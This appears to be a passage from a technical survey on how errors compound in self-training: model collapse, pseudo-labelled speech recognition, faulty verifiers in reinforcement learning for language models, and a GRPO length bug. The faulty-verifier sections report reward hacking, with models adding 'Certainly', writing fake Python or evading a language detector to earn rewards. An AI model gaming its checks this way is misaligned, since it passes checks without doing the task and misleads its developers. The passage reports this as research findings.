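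Suppose one report in a collection of 5,000 mentions a rare tumour. Even a model that reproduces every frequency perfectly has a 37% chance of writing 5,000 new reports without mentioning it. If each model trains only on its predecessor's reports, the chance that the tumour has disappeared is 69% by the fourth generation and 84% by the tenth. Once it disappears, it cannot return. Other rare findings become more common by chance, and each finding's expected frequency stays the same. A systematic skew would instead tend to move repeated runs in the same direction.

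Real generators often add a systematic loss to this random one. When He and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 5,000 radiology reports per generation, its vocabulary shrank from 6,025 words to 62 in four generations. When they increased the number of reports to 25,000 by the last generation, only 84 words remained, although a larger sample should protect rare words from chance. This probably happened because the model chose each word or word part from the 50 most likely candidates, with extra weight on the most probable, and so suppressed rare words every time.

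However, a shrinking vocabulary is not a reliable sign of collapse. When He and colleagues repeated the process with a larger model and records of glaucoma patients, the vocabulary more than tripled. Many of the new words were irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 79% less frequent.

### Whether keeping the original data is enough

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024), a reply to the work on collapse, argues that developers can avoid it by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. Proskurina and colleagues summarize this and related work more cautiously, saying it shows that enough human data can prevent or lessen collapse.

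A simplified case shows why keeping all the earlier data limits random errors. Suppose every round adds a batch as large as the original dataset, and each model reproduces the proportions of all the data so far, apart from chance. The second batch makes up half of the collection when it arrives, the third makes up a third, and so on, so each new random error has less influence. The typical squares of independent random errors add up, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds 1.65. The typical random error in a frequency is therefore at most 28% larger than in the original sample, however many rounds follow. Rare cases in the original data also remain available to every later model.

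Systematic errors add up because they are all in the same direction. The relevant sum is then 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows slowly but without limit. Keeping the original data therefore protects against the random loss of rare cases but only slows a systematic skew. Keeping the skew below a fixed bound requires new human labels in every round, as the data-feedback theorem shows.

A model may remain heavily skewed even with new human labels. Taori and Hashimoto kept all the old data and added human labels each round, but the imSitu models still ended at 95% or 97%, compared with a human figure of 70%.

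In the X-ray study, He and colleagues replaced part of each generation's artificial images with real ones, with mixed results. When half the images were real, the share of men in the fourth generation was 52.6%, close to the original 53.2%, but the effect varied across the proportions they tested.

Ages were harder to correct. Without real images, the distribution of ages in the fourth generation was 10.3 years from the original, measured by how far ages would have to shift for the two to match. With 75% real images, the distance was still 7.6 years. If the error had built up evenly over the generations, adding that many real images should have cut it to about a third. Most of the error therefore probably arises within a single training run, as most of the imSitu skew did. Keeping the original data cannot prevent an error that a model makes when it trains on real data alone.

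## Experiments with speech recognisers trained on machine transcripts

In the experiments described so far, retraining on machine output often made models worse. In speech recognition it usually makes them better, so developers have trained models on machine transcripts since the 1990s. Human transcripts are expensive because someone has to listen to every recording, but untranscribed recordings are plentiful.

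### How a recogniser learns from machine transcripts

*Iterative Pseudo-Labeling for Speech Recognition* (Xu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical procedure. Developers first train a recogniser on recordings that people have transcribed. The recogniser then transcribes a batch of new recordings with help from a language model, a separate program that estimates how likely a sequence of words is in ordinary text. It trains on these transcripts, called pseudo-labels, and on the human ones, with random parts of the sound hidden. It then transcribes another batch, and the cycle repeats. The same model is both teacher and student here, though developers can also use two separate models.

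The language model and the hidden sound supply the new information that self-training needs. Learning slowed considerably when Xu and colleagues removed either one, and the untranscribed recordings brought no benefit when they removed both.

The usual measure of success is the word error rate, which is the number of words that a recogniser replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a speaker says "the patient said she felt better" and the recogniser writes "the patient side felt much better". It has replaced "said", left out "she" and added "much", so the rate is three errors in six words, or 50%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words.

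### Gains despite mistakes in the transcripts

In *Unsupervised Training of a Speech Recognizer*, Kemp and Waibel (1999) started with 30 minutes of transcribed German television news. A recogniser trained on this had a word error rate of 32%. They used it to transcribe more news, discarded words with low confidence scores, and trained new recognisers on the rest. With 32 hours of untranscribed news, the error rate fell to 21.4%, but 53 hours brought no significant further gain. A recogniser trained on 15.5 hours of human transcripts reached 19.5%.

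A moderate filter worked best. On the noisier parts of the news, the error rate was 29.2% with no filter, 27.3% with a confidence cut-off of 0.5, and 28.3% with a cut-off of 0.9. Kemp and Waibel explain that a strict filter keeps mainly words the system already recognises well, so the system learns little from them.

The researchers also used human transcripts to simulate a perfect filter, which removed every wrong word and kept every right one. On 15.5 hours of recordings, this lowered the error rate only from 28.5% to 27.4%, whereas training on the human transcripts gave 24.6%. The filter closed less than a third of the gap because removing a wrong word doesn't supply the right one.

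In *Unsupervised acoustic model training*, Lamel, Gauvain and Adda (2002) also trained on machine transcripts of broadcast news. They found that the language model did not need texts from the same period as the recordings.

By 2020, some developers had stopped filtering machine transcripts. Xu and colleagues used 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks and 860 hours without transcripts, and kept every machine transcript. The error rate was 27.8% before they added machine transcripts. Three rounds of retraining from scratch lowered it to 17.1%, 15.8% and 15.1%, and continuous training with up to 80 rounds of new transcripts lowered it to 10.7%. They noticed that a language model's training text can contain the right answers if it includes the books in the recordings, but they reached similar error rates after removing the overlapping text and using more text of the same kind.

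The method still works with recent recognisers. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Align-Consistency*, also began with 100 transcribed hours, and trained their model to give similar outputs for two differently altered versions of each recording. With machine transcripts for 960 hours, the error rate on a difficult test fell from 22.9% to 9.6%. Human transcripts for the same 960 hours lowered it to 7.4%, so machine transcripts gave about 86% of the improvement that human transcripts did.

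A student model can tolerate only a limited number of mistakes in its training transcripts. *Improving Pseudo-label Training For End-to-end Speech Recognition Using Gradient Mask* (2021) compares students trained on 100 hours of human transcripts plus 860 hours of machine transcripts of varying quality.

| Word error rate of the machine transcripts | Word error rate of the student |
|---|---|
| About 2% | 7.6% |
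| About 5% | 9.4% |
| About 9% | 12.7% |
| About 15% | 18.9% |

The student trained on the worst transcripts did worse than a model trained on the 100 hours alone. The two columns may come from recordings of different difficulty, so the table doesn't show that students made more mistakes than their teachers. It also gives the number of mistakes in the transcripts but not how systematic they were.

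### When the teacher is confidently wrong

Suppose a teacher transcribes 10,000 words by speakers with one accent. It gets 9,000 right, with 95% confidence, and makes scattered mistakes on 900, with 60% confidence. The other 100 words are all "said", and each time the teacher writes "side" with 95% confidence. A filter that discards words below 90% confidence removes all 900 scattered mistakes, so the error rate of the transcripts falls from 10% to 1.1%. But the filter keeps all 100 errors on "said", so the student gets no correct label for that word in this accent and learns to write "side".

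Filtering can even make such an error worse. If the teacher had written "said" correctly in 20 of the 100 cases, but with only 70% confidence, the filter would discard those 20 and keep the 80 mistakes. The share of wrong labels for the word would rise from 80% to 100%.

A language model might prevent the mistake when "side" would make the sentence unlikely. It would help less with two similar surnames, since either could fit.

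### Inherited errors in African accents

*Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same confusion in real transcripts. The students were versions of Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers, trained on English recordings by speakers with African accents. In one training recording, the teacher wrote "side" for "said". The student later made the same mistake in a new recording, where the original Whisper model had made a different one. In another case, the teacher added the words "full stop" to the end of a sentence, and the student did the same with a new sentence. The paper gives these examples as illustrations and does not report how often students repeated a particular mistake.

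To measure the overall effect, the researchers divided ten accents, including Igbo, Hausa and Zulu, into two groups of five. They used human transcripts for one group and only audio for the other, then swapped the groups. The table gives average word error rates for two sizes of Whisper. The student had no human transcripts for the target accents, except in the last row.

| Further training | Whisper Tiny | Whisper Small |
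|---|---|---|
| None | 106.5% | 54.9% |
| Human transcripts of the other accents | 88.2% | 48.6% |
| Machine transcripts of the target accents | 89.3% | 47.2% |
| Only the confident machine transcripts | 88.7% | 48.8% |
| Machine transcripts, followed by the Pseudo2Real correction | 57.7% | 45.0% |
| Human transcripts of the target accents | 62.6% | 41.0% |

Machine transcripts helped both models, but keeping only the high-confidence ones made little difference for Tiny and slightly increased Small's error rate. This is consistent with many of the remaining mistakes being systematic, although filtering also reduces the amount of training data.

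Pseudo2Real tries to undo the teacher's mistakes by changing the student's weights. For the accents with human transcripts, Lin and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on the human transcripts and the other on machine transcripts. They subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's and added a fraction of the difference to the weights of the student for the target accents. If the teacher writes "side" for "said" in both groups of accents, the difference should include a correction for that mistake.

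The correction can do harm if the teacher's mistakes differ between accents. For Hausa speakers, it raised Whisper Small's error rate from 58.2% to 78.0%. Lin and colleagues therefore also tried dividing the speakers with human transcripts into eight groups by voice, computing a correction for each group and averaging the eight. In a test on five accents with a larger teacher, the student's average error rate was 45.0% without a correction, 45.3% with a single correction and 41.9% with the average of eight.

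Much of Whisper Tiny's large improvement on the Ijaw accent may come from adding fewer words rather than from recognising the accent better. Before the correction, its error rate on this accent was 158%, so it added at least 58 words for every 100 spoken. Afterwards the rate was 61%. Some of the test sets are also small. On the Twi accent, Tiny with the correction did better than a model trained on human transcripts, mainly because Tiny added 262 words and the other model added 670. But this test had only 58 recordings, so a few long runs of added words could account for much of the difference.

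### Correcting transcripts with a model that receives the audio

*ReHear* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites doubtful transcripts instead of discarding them. A second model takes the recording and the recogniser's draft transcript and produces a corrected version. It learns to do this from recordings with human transcripts, which pair many of the recogniser's mistakes with the right words. The recogniser then trains on the corrected transcripts, and the cycle repeats. Once training ends, the recogniser works without the second model.

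The experiments used a large version of Whisper and English recordings of business calls and meetings. Earnings-21, for example, is a collection of company earnings calls. About 11 hours of it had human transcripts for training, and 19 hours were treated as untranscribed. The table gives word error rates on test recordings, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Earnings-21 | Earnings-22 | SPGISpeech | AMI meetings |
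|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcripts only | 6.8% | 12.5% | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| With machine transcripts added | 8.0% | 14.0% | 2.8% | 16.5% |
| With filtered machine transcripts added | 7.6% | 13.6% | 2.6% | 11.0% |
| ReHear | 6.3% | 12.0% | 2.4% | 9.5% |

Ordinary machine transcripts increased the error rate in all four collections, most in meetings. Filters that required at least 95% confidence undid only part of this damage. Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to confirmation bias, the problem that Arazo and colleagues had found in image recognition.

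These results are consistent with the earlier successes. Xu and colleagues started with a much weaker recogniser, had far more untranscribed audio, and used a language model to improve the pseudo-labels. The ordinary machine transcripts in Liu and colleagues' comparison were Whisper's first choices, with no separate language model, so they gave the student little new information.

The benefit of ReHear depends on the second model receiving the audio. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the draft transcript, the error rate on Earnings-21 was 7.7%, close to the 8.0% with uncorrected transcripts. With text alone, a model can repair an implausible sentence, but it can't determine which of two plausible words the speaker used. The second model also has knowledge from earlier training on other data. The comparison therefore shows that a different source of information helps, but not that a recogniser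 can correct itself.

### Omitted and repeated passages

Mistakes can also spread within a single training run if the teacher changes along with the student. In *Pay Attention to CTC*, Haliassos, Mira and Petridis (2026) studied one such system, USR, which recognises speech from sound, lip movements or both. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so a bad transcript from the teacher can change the student, which in turn changes the teacher.

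USR has two parts that produce transcripts. One, called CTC, works through the recording in order and labels each moment separately. The other, the decoder, writes the transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends on those before it. The decoder is more accurate on familiar recordings, but on longer ones it can lose track of its position. One mistake then affects everything that follows, as in the earlier examples of chains of actions. In the main tests, the human-transcribed recordings lasted at most about six seconds, while the untranscribed ones lasted up to 24 seconds.

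On long recordings, USR sometimes left out whole passages. In one example, it omitted several sentences of a talk and transcribed only the end. In another example, it wrote "Sharry says" dozens of times in a row. USR discards pseudo-labels with less than 80% confidence, but this does little to prevent omissions, because missing words have no confidence score.

The remedy, USR 2.0, uses the more stable CTC output to guide the decoder. In about half of the training steps, the teacher's decoder receives the CTC transcript as its context instead of its own previous words. The student's decoder then learns from both kinds of pseudo-label. In the other half, the teacher's decoder uses its own previous words, so the student is also trained with the method it will use after training.

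| Test recordings | USR | USR 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, sound only | 25.3% | 15.4% |
| WildVSR, lip movements only | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| AVSpeech videos, sound and lip movements | 34.7% | 25.0% |

All three collections differ from the human-transcribed training data. The reference transcripts for AVSpeech came from Whisper, which itself sometimes invents text, as a later section describes. The AVSpeech figures, unlike the audiobook result, therefore measure disagreement with Whisper rather than with a human listener.

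The problem can go unnoticed if the model is tested only on familiar recordings. In another comparison, Haliassos and colleagues varied which pseudo-labels each part of the model learned from. When both parts learned only from the decoder's transcripts, the error rate was 2.8% on familiar talks but 52.3% on AVSpeech. When the CTC output guided the decoder throughout and the decoder learned from both kinds of pseudo-label, the error rate was 3.2% on familiar talks and 24.2% on AVSpeech.

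### Whether errors grow from round to round

None of these experiments shows whether a particular mistake grows over successive rounds or only passes from teacher to student. Lin and colleagues trained one generation of students, so they could see which mistakes the students inherited but not whether those mistakes would grow later.

Studies with several rounds usually report an average word error rate. This average fell every round in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and *Contrastive Semi-supervised Learning for ASR* (2021) reports that repeated relabelling improved ordinary pseudo-labelling on social media videos. But an average can improve while one group's results get worse. Suppose 2% of the speech comes from speakers with a certain accent. If their error rate doubles from 30% to 60% while everyone else's falls from 10% to 8%, the average still falls from 10.4% to 9.0%.

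Liu and colleagues found that ReHear's error rate on Earnings-21 rose slightly in later rounds. It was 6.48% after the first round, 6.35% after the second and 6.77% after the fifth. Overfitting may explain the rise, because the recogniser trained on the same recordings in every round. When the researchers shortened and slowed the training in each new round, the rate after the fifth was 6.53%. They don't give results by round for ordinary pseudo-labelling, where errors would be more likely to accumulate.

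The strongest sign that small errors grow comes from USR, whose decoder deteriorated more than BRAVEn's as recordings became longer. BRAVEn was trained without the loop between teacher and student, and Haliassos and colleagues suggest that this loop compounded USR's early mistakes. But the two systems differ in other ways, and USR did better than BRAVEn on all three collections in the table above. A cleaner test would train the same student twice, once with a changing teacher and once with a fixed one.

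Such a test would need human transcripts that researchers can break down by word and accent. In the "said" example, the student already writes "side" every time after one round, so the mistake cannot become more frequent for those speakers. It could still spread to other words or to speakers with other accents.

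## Experiments with faulty rewards for language models

Arithmetic allows a cleaner test than speech because a program can check every answer exactly. Egashira and colleagues could therefore add known errors to a verifier. They trained the same language models many times on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, changing only those errors. They used a correct verifier, which did not affect training, to count the right answers.

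### Sums with a deliberately faulty verifier

The two main models were Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with about 1.7 billion and 7 billion weights. The researchers set the difficulty of the sums so that both models initially solved roughly one in five. In each of 500 training steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new sums, and a variant of GRPO updated it based on whether the verifier marked each answer correct. No sum appeared twice, so the models could not memorise answers.

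Some verifiers made random errors, such as accepting half of all wrong answers. Others made errors triggered by features of the answer. They rejected right answers that contained (or lacked) a common mark for formatting formulas, or accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one or contained a certain word. The table shows the share of 500 new sums that the models answered correctly after training.

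| The verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the formula mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
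| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

### Ideal and delayed training

Egashira and colleagues sort the runs into four groups by outcome. In an ideal run, the verifier makes practically no errors and accuracy climbs as high as the method allows. In a delayed run, accuracy lags but eventually comes close to the ideal level. Random errors caused delayed runs, which is consistent with the J result.

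Systematic false negatives also mostly caused delay, because a model can learn to avoid the format that the verifier rejects, and its answers are then judged correctly. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

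Some OLMo runs do not clearly fit the description "delayed". When the verifier rejected half of the right answers at random, OLMo ended 13.5 points below its ideal run. Longer training might have closed this gap, but the experiment does not show that it would.

### Plateau

In a plateau, accuracy rises and then levels off too low. This happened when the verifier accepted near misses, which are easier to produce than exact answers. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, so the four answers to a sum usually earned the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from them.

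The "Certainly" trigger had a similar effect. The models learned to open with the word and then got most calculations right, although a right answer no longer earned more reward than a wrong one.

A model on a plateau may still be able to solve the sums, though less reliably. After training with the "Certainly" trigger, Qwen gave at least one right answer in 16 attempts for 90% of sums, compared with 91% after ideal training. The rise from 20.6% to 64.3% overstates how much training added, because the untrained model already reached 53.3% when the researchers made its choice of words less random.

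### Collapse

Collapse means that accuracy falls during training, as it did with the "python" trigger. The models learned to write what looked like a Python program and then state a result, rather than just adding the word to their usual working. They could not run the program, so the result was an arbitrary number. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one output gave −33.054.

Qwen came to write programs instead of ordinary calculations, because programs always earned the reward and calculations earned it only when the result was right. In the process, it largely lost its ability to do the sums. It produced a right answer within 16 attempts for 86% of them before training, but for only 4% by the end.

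Egashira and colleagues point out that collapse can occur even when the false-positive rate is very low at first.

### Conditional advantage

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the outputs that contain it, calculated from correct rewards. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. Suppose one of four answers is right. As in the earlier GRPO example, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A trigger that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while a trigger that appears only in wrong answers has −0.58.

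The researchers then collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's answers. For each of about 60 phrases, they trained the model with a verifier that accepted any answer containing it.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
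| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau whether they were common or rare. For example, the phrase "to the result" occurs in correct working when the model adds a number to the result of the previous step, so training spread this useful habit along with the phrase.

When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions that accompany each sum, and the trained model ended up repeating those instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was less than half as common, and the model learned to solve the sums without it, so the verifier's fault stopped mattering.

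This resembles the competition in the earlier theory, where the more common of two rewarded kinds of answer tends to win. But the phrase "reason step by" won even though it was initially less common than right answers (12.8% of answers against about 16%), probably because the same phrase earns the reward on every sum.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The four examples do not fit this rule. The product is positive for "add the first" and negative for "let me verify", yet "add the first" did more harm, so the two quantities have to be considered separately.

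Conditional advantage is more useful for explaining a failure than for preventing one. Developers can calculate it only if they already know the trigger and have correct verdicts for a sample of outputs, and if they knew the trigger, they would usually fix the verifier.

### How far the pattern holds

The main results also appeared with two other training methods, in repeated runs with different random seeds, and with a 32-billion-weight version of OLMo. The results differed more when training started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so that fault did no damage, but accepting near misses made it collapse unless the margin was only 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not encourage improvement, though this would explain a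 plateau better than a decline.

The damage also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the verifier accepted wrong answers with "python" only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% it was close to normal. At 50%, a right answer gets twice the average reward of a wrong one with the trigger, so training still favours getting the sum right.

### Near misses on one side

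A verifier with a lower error rate can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the rule that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer so that it accepted them on only one side, either slightly too high or slightly too low. The new rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo.

They attribute this to a training signal that pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's answers vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 5.

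| Answers that the verifier accepts | Accepted if the model aims for 100 | Accepted if the model aims for 105 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 95% | 84% |
| 100 to 110 | 48% | 68% |

A model that calculated perfectly would earn the full reward under either rule. A model that still makes mistakes earns most under the two-sided rule by aiming for the right answer, but under the one-sided rule it earns more by aiming for a wrong one, which gives it an incentive to err in one direction.

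### Alternating with a correct verifier

A correct verifier may be too expensive to use throughout training, so Egashira and colleagues tried using one for some steps and a faulty one for the rest. In runs that would otherwise have reached a plateau, using the correct verifier for one step in ten, or 3,200 of the 32,000 sums, was enough to reduce the plateau to a delay.

The same proportion only slightly slowed the collapse caused by "python". Accuracy did not collapse when every second step used a correct verifier.

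In most cases, the model kept using the trigger but combined it with correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and so provided no training signal, while the correct verifier continued to reward accuracy. The remedy therefore makes the fault harmless but does not remove the habit that the fault created.

### Random errors in large numbers

Random errors in the reward can be common without doing much damage. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems. They reversed the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and right ones did not. On MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, the model started at about 5% and reached 75.85% with correct rewards. It still reached 72.02% when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed. At 50%, where J is zero, training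 failed.

Every answer to an affected question had its reward reversed, but nothing about the question or answer predicted the reversal. The model also could not have memorised which questions were affected, because its scores levelled off within 150 steps, by which time it had seen at most about 19,200 of the 57,000 problems.

The result does not hold for every model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's poor tolerance of faulty rewards to weaker reasoning ability. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly concludes that the effect of such rewards depends on how capable the model already is at the task. Llama did not benefit from them in mathematics, but it improved on some logic tasks that it already handled well,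 even with random rewards.

### Why MATH-500 scores can mislead

Lv and colleagues also tried a reward that ignored the answers and counted uses of 40 stock phrases typical of careful reasoning. The model's score rose from 5% to a peak of 70.21%, less than 6 points below the peak with correct rewards. Most of the improvement therefore required no information about which answers were right, so this test is insensitive to errors in marking answers right or wrong.

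The score then fell because the model kept reconsidering its reasoning until it ran out of space for a final answer. A trigger that accompanies good answers at first can become harmful when training makes it too common. A developer who measured conditional advantage only at the start would miss this.

Some models may also have seen the test problems before. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards raised the same model's score by 21.4 points, not far below the 29.1 points from correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that such gains do not transfer to Llama or OLMo. The experiment with sums avoids this problem because a program generated new sums for every step.

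### Wrong answers in the answer key

A verifier that works perfectly can also give wrong verdicts if its answer key is faulty. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined a dataset that other researchers had used to show that models can learn from a key with no right answers. The key consisted of supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of them were correct. These had been counted as wrong because some problems had several valid answers and some answers were in an unexpected form.

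They removed those problems and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with a correct key, depending on the test, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. When the key contained random answers, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower after training than before.

With a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer, so J cannot be above zero, and it is below zero if any wrong answer matches the key. The theory then predicts that wrong answers will take over, and the model easily learned to match the wrong key. Its average reward was 149% higher than with a correct key, because the wrong keys were mistakes it already tended to make. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, the same problem other researchers had found with pseudo-labels. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when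 10% of the keys were wrong, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Qwen models, which still improved on new problems when almost the whole answer key was wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. The wrong answers in the key were those each model gave most often in 96 attempts. An answer counted as wrong if the verifier rejected it, so some of them may have been right.

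Zhu and Kang's most realistic test used human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection that pairs questions in English with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on corrected ones. The test set was also corrected, so mistakes in it did not cause the difference.

### Whether the results conflict

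Gupta and Joshi argue that the two papers disagree because they studied different errors. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that follow the model's own mistakes. This explains well how the damage arises, since only the second kind of error reinforces mistakes that recur.

But the results are closer than the titles suggest. When half of the answer key was wrong, Zhu and Kang's model lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 even with the best training method. When 40% of rewards were reversed, Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but much of the disagreement is about whether to call a loss of this size small.

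The type of error also does not explain why Llama collapsed at 30%, since the errors were the same for Qwen, and it does not settle whether errors do more harm when they affect all the answers to a question or only single answers. Lv and colleagues expected errors in single answers to have little effect on the final result. But a study led by Plesner, which the survey covers, found that reversing 10% of single rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% for whole questions lowered them by less than 2 points.

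Cai and colleagues also found a result that the simple division does not predict. Their verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. J was therefore at least 0.35, but training lowered a small Qwen model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. When a verifier also makes false positives, systematic false negatives may thus make a model worse instead of only delaying learning. With a correction designed for random errors, the average after training was about 32%. Zhu and Kang tried the same correction on their wrong answer keys, with the true error rate supplied, but it brought no consistent improvement.

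The survey's broader conclusion, that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, is based on a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematical tasks. The models rarely had more than 32 billion weights.

### How real verifiers err

Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and many had been rejected because their notation or format differed from the key's. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. In another study, repairing such false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%, so they can lower a model's final accuracy as well as slow its training.

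Software tests more often err in the other direction, by accepting incorrect programs. The original tests for one set of programming tasks accepted 15% of the programs that stricter tests rejected, although only about half of those programs proved to be wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an automated search sampled some of the tasks and, for 28.5% of them, found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests. Tests written by a language model can err the opposite way, and in one case 62% of them rejected the correct repair.

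Language models used as verifiers tend to accept too many answers. Cai and colleagues measured the errors of a rule-based verifier and a language-model verifier on MATH-500.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

Direct rewards from a language model also gave worse results in their training runs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.1% on six tests after training with the rule-based checker, but 29.6% with the language model as judge. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after training with the judge. Random errors should not push a model below its starting level when J is positive, so some of the judge's errors were probably systematic. In several other experiments in the survey, models trained against such judges came to produce nearly empty or meaningless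 outputs that the judges accepted.

A verifier's error rates, measured on a fixed set of answers, can also become outdated as the model it checks improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers, but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. These measurements were not made during reinforcement learning, and the survey found no direct measurement of how often verifiers with an answer key become less reliable during training.

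## Arithmetic mistakes in training code

Training can go wrong even when every label and verdict is right, because the code that turns them into updates may contain an arithmetic mistake. The program still runs and the model usually still improves, so the mistake is easy to miss. One such mistake remained in widely used software for about three years after its discovery.

### Dividing a penalty by the length of the answer

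A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and training changes the probability of each token. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, A. Its original formula then averages over the tokens of each answer, so in an answer of L tokens the push on each token is

A / L.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show that the divisor should be the same for every answer:

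A / C,

where C is a constant, such as the maximum length.

Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The original formula divides this by the answer's length, so each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Dividing by a constant C = 1,000 instead makes the penalty 0.001 per token in both cases. The original formula therefore discourages long wrong answers too little compared with short ones. Among right answers, dividing by length favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger share of the reward.

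Liu and colleagues found this division by length in all five open-source training programs they examined, although the programs used PPO, an older method whose published formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers copied it from the first stage of language-model training, where all texts are packed to the same length, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant.

Researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO's original formula and with a repaired one. Answers became longer in both cases as the reward rose. With the original formula, they kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving, whereas the repair limited this growth. On five tests, the repair made wrong answers substantially shorter and left accuracy about the same. But the repaired version also left out the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the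 comparison does not isolate the effect of the length correction.

The result matters because many researchers had taken longer answers as a sign of better reasoning, especially in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning. But the fault probably explains only part of that model's growth in length. Liu and colleagues found that its right answers averaged 4,965 characters, up from 621 before that training, and its wrong answers averaged 8,206, up from 1,039. Both grew about eightfold, although the fault should lengthen wrong answers more than right ones. The comparison is rough, because it omits answers that ran out of space and training changed which questions the model got wrong.

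### Whether the repair is worth its cost

Later studies agree on the direction of the bias but not on its importance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers, which fits the explanation that weak penalties cause the growth. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones under the original formula. By contrast, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. It describes the effect as more serious in GSPO, a related method.

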